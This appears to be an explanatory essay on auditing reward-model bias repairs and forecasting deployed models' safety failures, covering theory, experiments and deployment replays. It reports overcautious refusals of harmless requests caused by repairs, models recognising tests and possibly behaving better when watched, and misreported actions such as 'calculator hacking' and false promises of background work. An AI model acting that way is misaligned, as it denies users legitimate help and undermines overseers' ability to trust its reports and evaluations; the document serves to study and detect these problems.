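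The impossibility theorem states that, for any β, there are four reference policies that share the same audit answers, original scores, repaired scores and true rewards, but for which training leads to four different outcomes: success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. Ranking accuracy, or any other measure calculated from the audit data, is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit answer.

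The proof is a worked example with three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone, while the reward model adds up all three. The repair subtracts length. In the audit answers the three features are uncorrelated, but in each reference policy's answers length has a different correlation with the other two. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the repair changes the average of each feature by

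−(correlation between length and that feature) / β

Average length therefore falls by 1/β in every case. With β = 1, the other changes are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
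| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, longer answers tend to be less accurate, so accuracy improves when the policy stops pursuing length. In the last row they tend to be more accurate, so the same repair does damage. (The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where this table has −0.5, which makes the second feature fall instead of rise. The definitions count a change in either direction, and the argument works with either sign.)

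The auditor cannot see these correlations because the audit answers did not come from the reference policy. Knowing the true reward doesn't help, since it shows how good each audit answer is but not which answers the policy will write.

An auditor can get around the theorem if the audit answers come from the reference policy and the auditor knows β. The auditor can weight each answer by exp(score/β), once with the original scores and once with the repaired ones, and compare the weighted averages for each prompt. This estimates what the two ideal policies would write, without training them. It works poorly when training favours answers that the reference policy seldom writes, because the sample may not contain any.

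A repair can also change the spread of the scores, which affects training much as changing β would. Subtracting a bias can widen the spread as well as narrow it. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, it raises the average squared score from 1.25 to 2.

The choice of audit data can change the repair itself. In a simulation, the reward model's scores followed a curve as length increased, so the weight g depended on how long the audit answers were. With everything else the same, using shorter audit answers moved g from 1.0 to −1.4 and changed the outcome from harmful substitution to success with side effects.

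### What an auditor would have to measure

A second theorem shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring how the true reward and every unwanted feature differ between the two trained policies. This is almost true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by those differences, so the theorem is useful mainly for specifying what to measure. It applies however the developer made the repair, since the measurements require only the policies from before and after.

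The audit depends mainly on the auditor knowing which features are relevant. If the policy shifts towards a feature that nobody measures, this substitution looks like success or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel". The auditor also needs an independent measure of the true reward. Averages can hide a change that makes some answers more confident and others less so.

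### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found ten biases. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four policies at each setting. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to check general ability.

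| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at 8 points the policy became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these problems. The MMLU results would not have shown any of this.

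How much damage it caused is less certain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at 8 points runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the widening gap came from lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that optimizing for confidence made the policy less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model scored the policy's more confident answers higher. They also did not check whether the policy declined to answer more often, which could lower accuracy too, though they think this is unlikely.

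The penalty was also strong. At 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting 34 tokens raises the score by 2.7 points, about as much as the largest of the ten biases that Wang and colleagues found in this reward model. The results at 4 points per 100 tokens, which were mostly not statistically significant, suggest that a weaker penalty does less harm.

Correlated features do not always change together. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers endorsing the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the prompt and the language model. This suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

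Other attempts to control length have gone better. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary training against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So shorter answers need not be worse, but a higher chat score does not rule out side effects, just as MMLU scores did not reveal the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA.

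### Re-testing published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published repairs for length bias. The first is a calibration method by Huang and colleagues (2025). It fits a curve relating score to length across answers to many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores.

The second comes from Fein and colleagues. They record the reward model's internal activity on long correct answers and on concise ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. They then remove this direction before the reward model computes its score:

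h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the reward model, and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. In Fein and colleagues' own tests, this method reduced length bias on mathematics problems without significantly lowering accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. It also reduced the biases about hedging and answer position, but it did much less for sycophancy or for preferences about particular models' writing styles, which a single direction does not capture well.

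For the re-test, a small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best answer with and without the repairs. The calibration clearly succeeded by the usual measure, the correlation between score and length. Across all answers to AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average strength of that correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

But best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation between length and score rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The correlation within prompts can differ from the correlation across all answers because some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores. A curve fitted to all the answers combines these differences between prompts with the way scores vary with length within a prompt, so subtracting the curve can overcorrect.

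The win rates below, adjusted for length, show how often a judge preferred the repaired reward model's picks to the original's. A rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
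| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the preference for length in all three Skywork models. It significantly improved the picks of two reward models and worsened those of two others. Removing the direction improved the picks of four reward models and worsened those of one. On school mathematics, calibration lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

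Most of these effects are small, and the comparison between the two repairs calls for some caution. The re-test shares three authors with the paper that proposed the second repair, and it used only one setting for the calibration, although users can adjust its strength. Huang and colleagues had reported that training policies on calibrated scores raised their win rates by about 7 to 9.5 percentage points. The discrepancy between the two correlations matters more, because it shows that a repair can pass an audit while the bias that affects selection gets stronger.

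Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases and concluded that none reported enough evidence to confirm success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the re-test. Another twelve reported better answers from the policy but did not measure side effects adequately. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the repair's effect on the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence. This standard is strict, and many of the repairs may have worked.

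### Repairs to a harm category

The impossibility theorem shows that some cases cannot be told apart, but it does not establish how common they are or that audits usually mislead. Lamparth and colleagues chose the four reference policies to show that such cases exist, and they also cite evidence that audits are informative. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with varying amounts of label noise and found that benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

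Lamparth and colleagues do not repair a harm category in any of their experiments, and their definitions do not quite fit one. The repairs they study weaken the influence of a feature that shouldn't matter. A reward model that is lenient about private addresses needs the opposite repair, because supplying such an address should affect the score more than it does. The arithmetic behind the theorem still applies, so changing the weight on any feature also shifts whatever is correlated with it in the policy's answers.

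Repairing an error in a harm category can make the policy decline more harmless requests. Suppose a developer repairs the leniency in the earlier example by adding 1 point to the score for declining requests for private information. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy's rate of compliance falls from 6.9% to 1.0%. But if the reward model can't distinguish these requests from harmless ones, such as a request for a shop's address, refusals of those requests also gain a point. If the policy declined 2% of the harmless requests before the repair, it now declines 13%. The reward model's ranking accuracy on harmless requests would not change if it still scored helpful answers above refusals.

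There is some evidence that repairing other biases can affect refusals. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 study by George Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who reweighted preference data to make a reward model less biased. Its accuracy on one set of easy safety pairs fell by 44 percentage points. The researchers traced this to the reduced weight on pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, which shifted the reward model towards refusing harmless requests. They did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether one would have inherited the problem. Miao and colleagues (2025) noticed overcautious refusals in policies trained with a length penalty, but did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did measure refusals, and found that best-of-N picked refusals to harmless requests only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more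 often with their repaired reward model.

Averages over all prompts would hide such effects for a rare kind of request. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for a shop's address, the rise from 2% to 13% in the example adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Testing requests for private information and similar harmless requests separately is much more informative and needs fairly few answers. For an 80% chance of detecting the changes in the example at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 170 answers from each policy to the requests for private information and about 90 to the harmless ones.

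### A checklist for auditors

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for people who develop repairs and benchmarks. With harm categories added, an auditor could use them as follows:

1. Before testing the repair, list the features and categories it might affect. Include at least length, confidence, sycophancy, refusals of harmless requests and the most similar kinds of harm.
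2. Score the same answers with the original and the repaired reward model, and report the spread of the scores as well as ranking accuracy.
3. Measure the targeted bias among answers to the same prompt, not only across all prompts.
4. Train one policy on the original scores and another on the repaired scores, starting from the same reference policy. Compare their answers on everything in the list.
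5. Measure the quality of the answers with a judge or answer key that is independent of the reward model.
6. Repeat the comparison with a reference policy from another lineage. If the repair was fitted to audit data, refit it to data from a different source as well.
7. If quality has fallen, try the repair at partial strength.
8. State which features and categories were measured, and limit the claim of success to those.

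Best-of-N sampling can substitute for training in the fourth step and requires less compute. It can reveal many side effects, but it cannot detect problems caused by a change in the spread of the scores or by the policy's drift during training.

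## From audit prompts to the prompts users send

Training one policy on the original scores and another on the repaired ones shows how each answers the auditor's prompts. The harm a policy does after release also depends on how often users send each kind of prompt and how serious each failure is.

Suppose 99% of users' requests fall into a common category, on which the policy fails 2% of the time, and the other 1% fall into a rare category, on which it fails 30% of the time. An audit with equal numbers of prompts from each category would give a failure rate of 16%. Weighting the two rates by traffic gives 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.3%. If a failure in the rare category does 100 times as much harm as one in the common category, the rare category produces only 13% of the failures but 94% of the expected harm.

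The 2.3% estimates how often users will meet a failure. The policy fails on 30% of the rare requests, and these failures account for 94% of the expected harm, so a repair there would prevent the most harm. Halving the failure rate in the common category would cut the overall rate from 2.3% to 1.3% but expected harm by only 3%, while halving it in the rare category would barely change the overall rate but cut expected harm by 47%. The 16% applies only to the audit's own mix of prompts. It is useful for comparing two policies on the same test, but an audit with 90% common prompts would give a rate of 4.8% for the same policy.

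The 94% depends on a judgement about severity. If the rare failure were 10 times worse instead of 100, the share would be 60%. Most safety tests don't include such a judgement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled justification for the levels.

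Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the category's share of real queries. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure and taking the shares from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT:

| Category | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
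|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column here is the product of the other two, because the published values for the last two categories do not match that product. The failure rates differ by a factor of 9 and the expected failures by a factor of about 800. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble real queries in the same category, which may not be true. A benchmark prompt about violence may ask for help with an attack, while a real query with the same label may ask for a scene in a novel.

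### Reweighting an audit

An auditor who knows the real mix of prompts can correct the audit's average without running it again. Each result gets the weight

w = share of the category in real use / share of the category in the audit

and the corrected failure rate is the weighted average, Σ w · y / Σ w, where y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, use weights of this kind to estimate how a language model would score in deployment. In the example above, common prompts get a weight of 1.98 and rare ones 0.02, which turns 16% into 2.3%. An auditor can reweight a reward model's biases in the same way, and should, because some of them reverse from one topic to another. The weights correct only the mix of prompts, and do nothing about the completions changing during training.

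Reweighting becomes unreliable when a few results get very large weights. Suppose an auditor interested in rare harms tests 990 rare prompts and only 10 common ones. Each common prompt now has a weight of 99, and each rare one about 0.01. If common prompts fail 2% of the time, the true overall failure rate is still 2.3%. But there is an 82% chance that none of the ten common prompts fails, and the corrected estimate is then about 0.3%. If one fails, the estimate jumps to about 10%.

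The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², measures the problem. It is about 10 here, so for estimating the overall rate the 1,000 prompts are worth little more than the ten common ones. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which concerns simulated panels of consumers, describes a similar case in which 10,000 observations are worth only 100. Such weighting can make an intractable problem easy, but Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that it "can also give infinite variance".

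Weighting cannot make up for a kind of prompt the audit never included, because the formula would divide by zero and there would be no result to multiply. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes a model that fails only on prompts that make up almost none of the test and almost all of real use. Such a model will probably pass the test and then fail nearly every user. We therefore cannot use a clean result to bound the failure rate in real use without an assumption about how the two sets of prompts are related.

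Even with that assumption, finding no failures on 520 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.57%, according to Kaur. In a category with 10,000 real requests a day, that could mean up to 57 failures a day.

### How real prompts differ from test prompts

Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 on average when compared with each other and about 0.06 when compared with real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks to compare them with.

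OpenAI has compared failure rates directly. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the hard test prompts are real ones too, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models answered them badly. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Failures on hard test prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
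|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The two columns measure different things, since the second depends on how often users raise each subject. But someone who read only the first column would rank violence well above sexual content and miss the failures in the last two rows. The failure rate for extremism rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while both models had a failure rate of 0.0% on the hard prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such deliberately hard tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

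Models can also recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified 99 to 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. A policy that behaves better when it detects a test will fail less often in an audit than in real use.

To test a new model in conditions closer to real use before its release, Williams and colleagues replay real conversations. They take a conversation up to one of the user's messages, discard the old model's reply and have the new model write another. Language models then grade the new replies. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the replays correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while the hard prompts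 did so in 7.

The replays did not clearly beat a simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this failure, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that recent prompts are a good guide to what users will ask the next release, at least when the two releases offer similar features.

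Outsiders who lack access to private conversations can replay public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent OpenAI models. The failure rates they measured were typically within a factor of three of those in real use, but were much less accurate for failures involving tools and multi-step tasks. WildChat users knew their conversations would become public, so the dataset may contain few of the sensitive requests that matter most for privacy harms.

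### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Replaying works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a day at a billion conversations a day. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, behaviour that developers never saw in testing can become prominent after release simply because of the scale of use.

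One way to get more information from a small test is to measure how close each prompt comes to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest prompts, the scores roughly follow a straight line:

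log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least one in 10,000. The exponent of p goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The line predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would very probably have found nothing.

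Jones and colleagues tried this kind of forecasting on Claude models, using automatically written requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. The forecasts are still useful as a warning that a model with no failures in a small test will have some at a larger scale.

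Measuring small probabilities by repeated sampling alone takes many answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

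Their more efficient method applies the same kind of weights to answers instead of prompts. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If harmful answers are 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, each gets a weight of 0.001. Finding 50 among 500 samples then gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would probably contain none. The altered model must be able to produce every answer that the original can, for the same reason that an audit must include every kind of prompt. The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

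Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. The method extends test results to a larger number of similar prompts, but not to prompts of another kind.

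### Finding failures in users' reactions

Forecasts and replays with fixed graders also require someone to name the behaviour in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI published in January 2026 for finding failures that nobody has named. Language models read past ChatGPT conversations and look for places where the user's mood worsened. They assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, and quote their evidence. They then group similar cases to show recurring faults.

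Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost data. The method also reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without instructions about what to look for. On a test set with expert labels, newer models were better at finding failures and at rating their severity from 0 to 7.

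A doubled likelihood of violations is a fairly weak signal. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these and 1% of the others contain a violation, searching only the conversations with worsening moods would miss 82% of the violations. Sheahan does not report what share of violations the method misses in real use. That share can't be estimated from the test set, because it contains more failures than real traffic does.

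The method is especially likely to miss harms that users welcome. A user who asks for a stranger's home address and gets it has no reason to be upset, and the stranger isn't in the conversation. In a similar example from Sheahan, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The search flagged the conversation only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

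Users may also approve of conversations that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to leave users less in control of their own beliefs and decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. A search for unhappy users would tend to miss these conversations, and a reward model trained on the ratings could learn to favour them. Other harms go unnoticed, such as a confident error that the user never checks. The language models found some faults that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where something else had drawn their attention.

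Privacy limits the method further. OpenAI searches only the conversations of users whose settings allow it, and people with something sensitive to ask may be more likely to opt out. Outside researchers cannot read the conversations to check the findings.

### Auditing early or watching real use

An audit of the reward model takes place before training and can cover a harm no matter how rarely users ask for it. Real use includes requests that no auditor would have thought of, at the rates users actually make them, but it reveals a failure only after someone has encountered it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) recommends replaying conversations to find most kinds of misbehaviour and using traditional tests for rare, severe risks. It reports that replays can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening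 ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* likewise explains that the company adds deliberately difficult tests because conversations about mental health and other sensitive subjects are so rare.

The early audit deserves more weight when a harm is rare but could be severe, since waiting for evidence from real use means waiting until people have been harmed. Real use is the better guide to frequent, mild faults such as ChatGPT's goblins. In practice, developers seem to favour evidence from real use and from their own attacks on the model. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of people who develop safety benchmarks, reports that participants in industry relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they contrasted with published benchmarks.

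The audit and the logs also supply different parts of the same calculation. In the example at the start of this section, the 30% failure rate comes from the audit and the 1% share of traffic comes from the logs. A developer can also draw the audit's prompts from the logs, taking more from the rare category and correcting for this with weights. Each rare prompt then has a small weight, so the estimate stays stable as long as the sample also includes plenty of ordinary prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar method for estimating rare risks.

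Privacy harms are hard to test by replaying old conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details before replaying them, but without the name, a request for a private person's address may no longer be recognizable as one. An auditor could insert invented names, but this would make the prompts less realistic. Old logs also contain few requests that rely on abilities earlier models lacked. If the new model can search public records and its predecessor could not, users may start asking for addresses far more often than they did in the logs.
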